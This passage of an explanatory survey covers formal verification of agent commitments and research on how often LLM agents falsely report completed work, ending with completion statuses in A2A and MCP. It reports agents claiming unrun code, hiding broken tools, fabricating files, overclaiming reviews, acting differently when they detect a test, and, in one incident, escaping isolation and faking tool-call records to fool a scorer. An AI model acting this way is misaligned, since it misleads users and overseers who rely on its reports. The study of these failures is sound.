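| 5 | The merchant owes a receipt | The merchant sends it (to 7) |
| 6 | Failure, with payment still owed | None |
| 7 | Sale complete | None |

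Suppose the designer wants every debt to end in payment or cancellation. In the temporal logic used for the fish market, this is

AG(owes → AF(paid ∨ cancelled)),

or "whenever the customer owes payment, then in every possible future the customer eventually pays or someone cancels the commitment".

To test this, the checker first marks the states in which the customer has paid, 5 and 7. It then marks any state whose next steps all lead to marked states, and repeats this until nothing changes. State 4 is never marked, because one of its steps leads to state 6. The customer owes payment in state 4, so the property fails. The checker prints the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 as a counterexample. In this path, the customer orders the goods, receives them and refuses to pay.

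The designer can then change the protocol. NetBill removes this path by encrypting the file, so a customer who has not paid cannot read it without the key.

### MABLE: checking what agents believe

A model checker can also work with belief-based definitions if the agents have beliefs that it can look up. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) describes MABLE, a programming language built for this purpose. MABLE resembles C, but each agent also has data structures for its beliefs, desires and intentions. A compiler translates the program into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker.

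In their main test, an agent starts with the beliefs that a is 10, b is 2 and c is 5, and sends one of these facts, chosen at random, to a second agent. SPIN confirmed that whenever the first agent is about to send *inform* with the content "a is 10", it believes that a is 10. When Wooldridge and colleagues deleted the line that gave the agent this belief and let it send *inform* unconditionally, the check failed. This is the conformance test that FIPA had left to further work, and it does not need the manual proof that Wooldridge's earlier method required.

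MABLE claims can also mention facts. An agent learns the value of a global variable by executing an *observe* statement, and its belief goes out of date if another agent later changes the variable. A developer could therefore check whether an agent reports a refund only when it *believes* the customer has the money, and separately whether it reports one only when the customer *has* the money. An agent relying on an outdated observation would pass the first check but fail the second.

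All of this applies only to agents written in MABLE, so a buyer still cannot test a stranger's program. The whole system must also be finite and closed. It can take no input while it runs, so developers have to write the outside world as one more agent. Even for a 250-line program in which one agent offers a task to two bidders, checking each property took about six minutes on a 500 MHz PC.

### Commitments inside the logic

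Several groups checked commitment protocols by representing each commitment as an ordinary variable or process in an existing tool. Bentahar, El-Menshawy and colleagues (2012) objected in *Communicative Commitments* that this reduces a commitment to a token. A variable called "owes payment" changes whenever the programmer's code changes it, and nothing in the tool connects the variable with what owing means.

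El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2011), in *On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time*, had instead added commitments to the logic. Their logic, CTLC, has three new operators: C(i, j, φ) for "i is committed to j that φ", Fu for "fulfilled" and Vi for "violated". Each commitment has a set of states, which the checker computes from the local states of the debtor i and the creditor j, and φ must be true in all of them. The debtor fulfils the commitment when the system reaches one of these states, and violates it when the system has not reached any of them and no longer can.

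They built this into MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, and tested seven properties of NetBill. All seven held, but one of them was

EF Vi(C(Cus, Mer, pay)),

where E means "in at least one possible future". In words, the customer *can* break the commitment to pay. Because this is true, "customers always pay" is false, and the path to the violation is the counterexample. A reader who sees only that a protocol passed all its tests would miss this.

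In the early definitions, a commitment was still active at the moment it was fulfilled, so a customer who had just paid $500 would still owe it. El Kholy and colleagues later corrected this and added conditional commitments. They call a commitment strong if its condition can come true, as when a pharmacist promises medicine to a patient who shows a prescription and pays. Without this requirement, an agent could promise a refund on a condition that never arises, without ever breaking the promise.

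The group had also dropped the violation operator by then. El Kholy and colleagues write a violation of a commitment C as

EF(C ∧ AG ¬Fu(C)),

that is, the system can reach a state in which C is active and from which no future fulfils it. This is more lenient than the property in the NetBill example. A customer who could pay at any time but never does would not count as a violator under this formula, because fulfilment always remains possible.

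### How large a protocol the tools can check

The number of states grows very quickly with the number of agents. *Formal Specification and Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Conditional Commitments and their Applications* (El Kholy, 2016) extended the NetBill experiments to 45 agents. Each group of three consists of a customer, a merchant and an extra agent that represents the protocol.

| Agents | Reachable states | Time |
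|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.02 seconds |
| 30 | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | 19 seconds |
| 45 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 13 hours |

One group has 12 states, so ten groups running side by side have 12¹⁰. The checker can handle this many because it is symbolic, meaning it represents a whole set of states by a compact Boolean function instead of listing them one by one. Even so, adding the last 15 agents raised the time from seconds to hours.

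Bentahar and colleagues showed that the general difficulty of checking CTLC depends on how the developer supplies the model. For an explicit model, which lists every state and transition, the problem is P-complete. The time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the model and the length of the formula, and the problem is among the hardest for which this is true. Real tools read a concurrent program, which describes each agent separately and leaves the checker to combine the descriptions. For concurrent programs, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the program's description, but every known method can take exponential time.

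Model checking for CTL, the ordinary temporal logic that CTLC extends, has the same complexity in both cases. El Kholy proved that this complexity also holds for the logic with conditional commitments. Adding commitments therefore does not move model checking into a harder complexity class, and the main obstacle is the number of combined states.

### Can the creditor tell?

A protocol can pass all these checks and still leave the creditor unable to tell whether the debtor has complied, because the creditor, unlike the checker, does not have access to every state of the model. In 2015, *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, made it a property to test whether a protocol's design lets the participants verify each other's compliance. The test does not depend on how the agents make their decisions.

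At a shop counter, the customer and the shopkeeper both see the money and the goods change hands, so each can tell whether the other has complied. If a courier delivers the goods instead, the shopkeeper does not see the delivery, so he cannot tell whether the shop has met its own commitment. Buying and delivering may each be verifiable alone, but the combination is not. Baldoni and colleagues prove the general result that joining two verifiable protocols can produce one that is not verifiable.

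They repair such a protocol by adding a message for each relevant event that some participant cannot see. The designer picks a participant who can see the event, and in the message that participant claims that it occurred. The claim is a dialectical commitment, so the courier who reports a delivery is answerable for the report. The other participants agree to treat the claim as if they had seen the event themselves.

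On order 1182, the employee is the creditor. Suppose the employee has no access to the payment system. One extra message from the payment service changes what the employee can tell:

| What the bank does | Employee's record as it stands | Employee's record with the extra message |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the customer | "Refund issued" from the agent | "Refund issued" from the agent, "paid" from the service |
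| Rejects the refund | "Refund issued" from the agent | "Refund issued" from the agent, "rejected" from the service |

Without the extra message, the two records are identical, so the breach can't be inferred from them. The service has to report rejections as well as payments, because a missing payment report could mean either a rejection or a delay, and Baldoni and colleagues left deadlines to future work.

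The method depends on trust in whoever makes the claim. Baldoni and colleagues call a protocol weakly verifiable if the creditor accepts that the debtor has fulfilled the commitment, whether or not it has. Their procedure allows any participant who can see the event to make the claim, including the debtor. If the agent and the employee were the only participants, only the agent would know whether it had sent the email, and the procedure would add a message from the agent saying that it had, which is the same completion report the employee wanted to check. A designer using this method to check completion reports should therefore require the claim to come from someone other than the debtor.

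### What the proofs assume

A proof applies only to the model, which may leave out the step that fails in practice. El Menshawy and colleagues omitted NetBill's banking procedures and assumed that a merchant who receives a payment order can collect the money. Wooldridge's proofs from program text had the same weakness. If the model of order 1182 leaves out the bank's rejection, no counterexample can include it.

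The model must also include the ways agents misbehave. Bentahar and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect agents from competing vendors to follow a protocol. Yet El Kholy's larger NetBill model represents only the fulfilment of its main commitments, on the grounds that once a strong commitment's condition holds, its promised result must hold too. Results from that model are therefore of little use for judging what happens when a customer takes the goods and keeps the money.

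Finally, the program that runs has to match the one that was checked. Wooldridge and colleagues suggested generating Java code from verified MABLE programs, but admitted it would be plausible, "if not entirely accurate", to claim that such code respects FIPA's definitions.

### Proofs about a system that contains an LLM

A developer can write an exact model of the harness around an LLM agent, specifying which tools it offers, which calls it rejects and what order messages may follow, but nobody can write an exact model of how the language model chooses its words. The cautious solution is to assume that the language model may output anything at any step, and to prove only properties that hold whatever it outputs.

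| Property for order 1182 | Provable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never refunds the order twice | Yes | The harness can refuse a second refund call |
| The agent emails only the address on the order | Yes | The harness can check the recipient |
| The agent eventually emails the customer | No | The model may never request the email tool |
| The agent writes "customer emailed" only if an email went out | No | The model can write this at any time |

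The counterexample to the last property is a single step in which the model immediately ends its turn with "Customer emailed". The harness could prevent this by holding back the final message until an email has gone out. The sentence would then be true whenever it appeared, but the agent could not report that the mail server was down. The harness could instead fill in a status field from its own log, which would make the field reliable but not the prose next to it.

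*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this approach to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Metere analyses the scripts, checks each tool call against a list of declared permissions and treats the language model as an adversary. With ten permissions and eight calls, the checker has to consider about 214 million sequences, which is feasible. But the proof covers only tool calls and their effects, not messages to the user, so an agent can falsely report "Customer emailed" without violating the proven property.

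Blocking unsafe actions also does not ensure that agents complete their tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites one in which safeguards stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly without breaking a safety rule, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

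Recent work on agent protocols mostly concerns the parts that a developer can model exactly. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) covers five protocols, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. It translates their rules into TLA+, a specification language with its own model checker, and replays the checker's counterexamples on real software where possible. A successful replay shows that the flaw exists in the software as well as in the model. A property that passes can't be tested this way, because a pass produces no path to replay. *AgentRFC* (2026), which also combines model checking with replay, notes that the checker explores only a finite instance of the protocol.

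*μACP* (2026), another protocol checked in TLA+, leaves out the content of messages, so "refund issued" and "refund failed" are the same message in its model. Its proofs show, for example, that message headers keep a fixed size and that resource counters never fall below zero. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), no known work had used classical multi-agent model checking to test whether LLM agents follow a negotiation protocol. That paper's own system checks individual messages at run time instead.

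For small tasks, a developer can test which actions a language model chooses instead of assuming it could output anything. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that turns each reachable state into a prompt, records the action the language model chooses and then model-checks the resulting system. This works if the choice depends only on the current state and there are few enough states to go through. A completion report depends on a whole transcript, and there are far too many possible transcripts to try them all.

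Someone also has to write the property in formal terms, and a language model may not do this reliably. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations from English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. If the translation is wrong, a checker could correctly prove a property that the developer did not intend.

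## How often LLM agents report work they did not do, 2025 to 2026

A proof about the harness does not prevent the language model from writing "Customer emailed" when no email was sent. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often agents make such false reports.

### Documented cases

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. They had tested an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, without a tool for running code. The model often told users that it had run code, which it could not have done. Asked for a large prime number, it described generating and testing one in Python, and when the user pointed out that the number was not prime, it blamed a copying error. In another conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop, outside ChatGPT.

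False reports also turn up in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models in June, includes a review of 886 sessions in which Mythos 5 did day-to-day work inside Anthropic. According to a summary in *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the review found six recurring kinds of failure. Among other things, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts, as an agent does when it reads "queued" and writes "Refund issued".

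A company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a product it is launching, so its disclosure that an agent reported work it did not do is good evidence that this happens. To measure how often it happens, researchers also need to count the times an agent could have reported accurately.

### Tasks that agents cannot complete

Guo and colleagues gave agents 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as asked, 40 of each of five types. In one type, the user wants an answer based on an attached file, but the tool for opening it is broken. The instructions never encourage the agent to lie. Guo and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each agent had disclosed the problem.

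| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Average over 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the information | Answering without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is readable | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| The agent has no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% |
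| | Making up the file | 22.3% |
| The document does not exist online | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% |
| | Making up the file | 45.0% |

Models differed widely. With the broken reading tool, Kimi-k2 hid the failure in 97.5% of tasks and GPT-4.1 in 27.5%. The figures for made-up files are conservative because an agent counted as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 also often wrote substitute files but labelled them as such.

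Some undisclosed failures resulted from the task instructions. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left little room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rate of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. In a separate test, they told the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual, and the rates fell from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%.

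Guo and colleagues also tried giving agents a dedicated tool for reporting failure, roughly equivalent to FIPA's *failure* message. When the reading tool was broken, undisclosed failures dropped from 92.5% to 25%. When the file lacked the information, they dropped only from 90% to 67.5%. The failure-reporting tool may have helped less in the second case because a broken tool returns an error message, whereas an agent has to work out for itself that a file doesn't answer the question.

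### Failed tasks that agents call successes

Guo and colleagues deliberately blocked every task, so their rates describe agents that have already hit an obstacle. Advani instead analysed 9,876 existing runs from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. At the end of each run, software compares the database with the state it should be in. The agents failed 1,730 of the runs.

Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. Messages with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" counted as false successes, and those with phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" counted as honest failures. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases.

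| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

A person checked 200 of the labels and found that 91.5% were right. Some of the false successes may be partly true reports, because the database check covers the whole task. If an agent makes one change correctly, reports it and overlooks another, it fails the task, but its message can still match the pattern for a claim of success.

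The telecom result is the most interesting one for system designers. Only the agent can change the database in the airline and retail tasks, but in telecom the simulated customer can also act and can independently check the state of the system. A customer whose phone still has no signal can object before the agent closes the case. Advani does not claim that this caused the difference, because telecom is the only domain of this kind in the data, has just 15 false successes, and differs from the other domains in other ways.

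False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model is a reasoning model, but its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

In AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so Advani did not need to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had an explicit status. That figure excludes two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, and it comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

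Advani then tested whether other language models could spot the false successes. Five models read the tau2-bench runs under several sets of instructions and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score was 0.64. Giving the judges the official description of what each task required did not help.

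If a company had time to review 10% of its runs and let the best judge choose them, it would find 13% of the false successes. Choosing at random would find 10%. The judges responded to confident language, and tended to rate false successes as more complete than failures that the agent had admitted. Someone who pastes "Refund issued and customer emailed" into a second chatbot and asks whether the job is done may therefore get little more than an echo of the first agent's confidence. (A simple classifier trained on word patterns found 72% of the false successes at the same review rate, though half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.)

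### Reviews that leave files unread

Smyth and colleagues studied what agents report after long tasks that they *can* complete. Their test, OverclaimBench, consists of five review jobs of 100 to 519 files each, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The researchers ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review, and their prompts don't pressure it to cheat.

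Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools so the test would resemble normal use.

To measure what an agent read, software lists every line of text that appears in only one file. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in a tool result, whether the agent opened the file or a search displayed the line. Reading by subagents also counts, but seeing only the file's name does not count. This standard is very lenient, since one line is enough for a file of any length, but agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

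Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and sorted the 774 incomplete runs:

| Verdict | Meaning | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaim | The report falsely claims a full reading | 409 | 52.8% |
| Omission | The report does not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admission | The report discloses the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

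Smyth and colleagues count both overclaims and omissions as "misleading", which gives their headline figure of 80.4%. Their judge's task was much easier than that of Advani's judge, because software had already established what the agent had read and the judge only had to interpret what the report claimed. When they repeated each judgement eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that its verdicts are correct.

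In one extreme overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but reported having read all of them in full. In a subtler case of omission, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service but did not mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. By contrast, in one run Claude Opus 5 told the user that 113 unread proofs were the main gap in its review.

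The twelve models also differed in how their reports misled. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and did not disclose the unfinished work in another 65.9%, so about three quarters of those runs ended in a misleading report. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 59% of its incomplete runs and never misled by omission alone. Grok-4.6 had by far the lowest rate of explicit false claims, but Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports once omissions were included.

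#### Planted defects

Smyth and colleagues hid one to four serious defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. Agents missed 58.2% of the defects in runs where they overclaimed, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file.

Runs in which the agent admitted gaps in its review missed 76.8% of the defects, the highest share of any group. Many of these runs reviewed the proofs, where defects were hardest to find. An honest report therefore doesn't show that the review was thorough. It is still useful because the reader knows defects may remain, whereas a reader who believes "I read everything" has a reason to stop looking.

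#### Requiring subagents

One obvious remedy is to have the agent split the reading among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that touched every file | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Misleading reports among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
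| Misleading reports among all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Smyth and colleagues stress the second row and rightly conclude that delegation does not make reports more honest. A user would also care about the third row. The total number of misleading reports fell by a third because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But delegation adds a new risk, since an agent can pass on a subagent's claim without checking it.

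All these figures come from demanding jobs. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Complaints in real coding sessions

Experiments cannot show how often misreporting disrupts people's work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for misreporting in 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. Using GPT-5.4, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Two experts checked a sample and judged 93% of the sampled episodes genuine.

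Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600. Typically the agent announced that a test, an upload or a deployment had succeeded, and the next turn showed that it had not. Even if every one of these episodes came from a different session, fewer than one session in five contained a false report that a developer challenged.

The true number of false reports is probably higher, because the data include only those that developers noticed and objected to. Among episodes of all kinds with a resolution visible in the log, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 2.99%.

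Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This may not mean that agents made more false reports, because the rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period. The increase was also not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line agents when each group was considered separately. Some of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions in the data, where self-reporting problems are more common.

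### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

According to Smyth and colleagues, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI looks for in coding traffic, and Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims".

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the June card that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

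In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have read everything in 73.6% of the runs in which it had not. The two results are compatible because the failures in Anthropic's test appear in the session, where the model can find them. The transcript in OverclaimBench doesn't flag unread files, so the agent has to notice for itself that it hasn't read them. Models may have learned to admit visible failures without learning to check whether they have finished.

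Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out in September. It reports that, in an automated audit of its behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. But the model was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low.

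Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being audited. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis of the models' internal states. In 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1, and 43% for its successor Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If models report more carefully when they suspect a test, the audit will understate how often they make false claims in ordinary use.

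Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the newest of these models, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), too late for any of the studies above to include it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, still includes advice for cases in which "a turn ends before the work is done".

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The main figures run from under 5% to over 80%, but they do not measure the same thing.

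| Source | Rate | Share of what? | What decides whether the report is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 62.5% (broken reading tool) | Tasks that the agent could not complete | The obstacle that the researchers had set up |
| Advani | 45–48% (airline and retail) | Failed runs | The end state |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80.4% | Reviews with unread files | The transcript |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected | The developer's objection and the log |
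| Digital Applied, on Anthropic's test | 4.6% (Fable 5) | Summaries of a failed coding session | The record of that session |

The rate depends heavily on which runs the denominator includes. Advani's 616 false successes are 36% of failed runs but 6% of all runs. OverclaimBench's 80.4% falls to 55% if we also count the runs in which the agent touched every file.

Rates among failures can make a better agent look worse. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and falsely reports success on 50 of those failures. A newer version fails only 40 and falsely reports success on 30. Its false-success rate among failures has risen from 50% to 75%, although users receive fewer false reports. Requiring subagents in OverclaimBench had the same effect.

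The studies also differ on whether an agent's silence counts as a false success. Advani counts only cases where the agent claims completion in its closing message or status. Smyth and colleagues and Guo and colleagues also count cases where the agent doesn't mention work it left undone.

It also matters what a report is checked against, because false success and overclaiming can each occur without the other. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 files of a payments service, "not a sample", when it had left 46 unopened. It still found three of the four planted defects, so a tester who graded only the findings would have given it a good mark and missed the false claim that it had read every file.

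The reverse happens when an agent accurately reports what its tools returned, but the tools were wrong. If the payment service had returned "refund paid" by mistake, an agent that wrote "Refund issued" would have reported a false success, even though its transcript supported the claim.

Therefore, nobody can quote a general rate at which LLM agents misreport their work. A shop that wants to know how far to trust its refund agent would have to check a sample of that agent's reports against the payment records and the mail server.

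### Possible causes

Most of these researchers suspect that training contributes to false reports. Developers train agents by having a grader score their attempts, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final message, a convincing false claim of completion can score as well as a true one, and admitting that the work was not done may score worse. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that a model can take a shortcut while its output "still looks correct".

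In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. This is the best direct evidence of the cause, because OpenAI can inspect how it trained its models.

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could have this effect. The grader may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing claim that it was finished, so the model learned to make the claim. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported. Training would then not have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs. A grader that can read the transcript would help with the first problem, while the second calls for harder training tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

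To reduce false reports, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This seems to have worked only for some kinds of failure. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a document that did not exist, it disclosed the problem every time, but when the file reader was broken, it hid the problem in 62.5% of tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. These results would be expected if the models had learned to admit only the kinds of failure they had practised on.

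In AppWorld, Advani found that agents claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. Saving effort cannot fully explain these false claims, because agents with that motive should make them most on hard tasks. The evaluation group METR found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, but this does not contradict Advani's finding, because cheating and false reporting are different behaviours.

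Lost context probably explains some cases. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues noted that o3 does not keep its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. When a user asks how it found a number, it no longer has a record of that reasoning and may invent an answer. This explanation fits OverclaimBench poorly. The largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, and the Sonnet 5 run that touched one proof out of 240 had very little context to lose. The role of lost context in real coding sessions is less clear. Tang and colleagues traced 4.3% of all episodes to it, but they could not determine a cause in 48% of the cases of inaccurate self-reporting.

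Agents also misread what their tools return. An error such as "file not found" reaches the model as one more line of text, and Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treat it as a minor glitch. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model had silently rewritten the faulty step in its correct form. It also reported that every step came with a justification, when the faulty one had none. The faulty step was in the model's context, but the model described the proof it expected to find. An agent that expects refunds to succeed could misread a refund status of "queued" in the same way.

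Imitation may also play a part. Claiming to have used a laptop gained o3 nothing, but many people who write about a calculation really have used a laptop for it. A model trained on human writing could produce such a claim because a person would typically make it at that point.

### Evidence about intent

None of these rates measures lying. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but they define it as a report that makes the task look more successful than the record shows, and they argue that this can happen without any intent to deceive.

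Some transcripts rule out innocent misreading. In one of Guo and colleagues' medical tasks, the log contains the line "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave a specific dose of the drug Xarelto with a plausible explanation. It had the failed search in its context and answered as if the search had worked. The transcript cannot show whether the agent was trying to mislead the user or just filling in the answer the task required.

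The clearest signs that agents misreport their work on purpose come from a 2026 incident at OpenAI. Agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. METR investigated, and Smyth and colleagues report its main findings. The agents expected the scorer to inspect the records of their work, and they tried out ways to tamper with those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

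Agents that fake records because they expect an inspection have done more than lose track of an unfinished step. But these agents were trying to fool a scorer in a test, and false completion reports sent to customers may not all have the same motive. The incident also shows that checking completion reports against transcripts is of little use if the agent can write to the transcript.

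## Fitting commitments to LLM agents and their protocols, 2024 to 2026

An LLM agent that works for another program can report completion in a status field as well as in prose. Two open protocols define such fields, but a "completed" task means something quite different in each. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google developed, lets one agent hand a task to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects a model to tools.

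### A completed task in A2A

In A2A, a client hands work to a remote agent, which creates a task and reports its state, such as "working", "failed" or "completed". The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines "completed" as "finished successfully" but does not define success. Every task must have an identifier and a status, but the outputs, the message history and the time of the status are optional, so a remote agent can mark the refund of order 1182 as completed and send nothing else.

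The client has no right to inspect the work either. One of A2A's guiding principles is "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate without sharing their plans, internal thoughts or tool implementations. This puts the client in the same position as the buyer's agent of the 1990s. A remote agent may attach a log of its tool calls but is not required to.

Suppose the shop's order system passes order 1182 to a refund agent over A2A. The agent marks the task as completed on Monday, and the bank rejects the refund on Wednesday. A completed task can't restart, and a client that sends it another message gets an error. According to the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* guide, the client has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one. The rule suits a client that wants a revision, such as the one in the guide's example that receives a picture of a sailboat and then asks for the boat to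 be red. After a false report, however, the rule leaves the old task marked "completed" for good. The one benefit is that an agent following the protocol cannot quietly rewrite its earlier report.

The client may reject a result, but A2A has no message for disputing one. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared five protocols and found that neither A2A nor MCP lets an agent formally challenge a claim and get an answer. They sketch a message that names the disputed claim, the challenger and the reason, and includes a field for demanding evidence. Developers could add it to A2A as an extension, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one.

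A careful agent can still report the refund properly by leaving the task in the "working" state until the bank decides, then choosing "completed" or "failed". By default the client's request stays open until the task ends or needs input, so if the decision takes days, the client should ask for an immediate reply and sign up for notifications. The missing email is harder to report because a task has only one state. If the money arrives but no email goes out, neither "completed" nor "failed" describes the result well. The client can avoid this by making the refund and the email separate tasks.

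### A complete result in MCP

Model Context Protocol (MCP) statuses come from the server that provides the tool, not from the model, so they are better evidence than the model's own prose. But they guarantee less than their names suggest. In an example from the protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past. The result has the type "complete", and a separate field, isError, is set to true. "Complete" therefore means that the call has produced a final answer, which may be that the operation failed.

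The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, an extension for slow operations, follows the same rule. A task is "completed" once the tool returns a result, even an error, and "failed" only if there is an error in JSON-RPC, the underlying request format. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes this as a clearer separation between protocol errors and task errors. That helps programmers, but a harness that showed users "completed" without checking isError would misreport tool errors as successes, without the model's involvement. A careless programmer could also misread the reply to a client's query about an unfinished task, which has the status "working" but the result type "complete" because the query itself succeeded.

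Unlike A2A, MCP requires a completed task to include its result. A tool can also publish an output schema that its structured results must fit. For example, a schema could require a field called "refund_status" with the value "queued", "paid" or "rejected". A result of "paid" would fit the schema whether or not the customer had received the money.

The payment service's response for order 1182 depends on what it treats as the job. The Model Context Protocol's overview page, also titled *Tasks*, advises a server that queues work to return a task when it creates the job and resolve the task when the job completes. The protocol allows the service to count the bank's decision as part of the job and report "working" until the bank decides, or to count only the submission and immediately return a complete result containing the word "queued".

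### Comparison with inform-done

| | FIPA *inform-done* | A2A "completed" | MCP "completed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends it | The agent that did the work | The agent that did the work | The tool's server |
| What it means | The action has been done | The task finished successfully | The call returned a result, possibly an error |
| What must come with it | A statement of what was done | A task identifier | The result |
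| Condition on the sender | It believes the statement | None beyond the meaning | None beyond the meaning |

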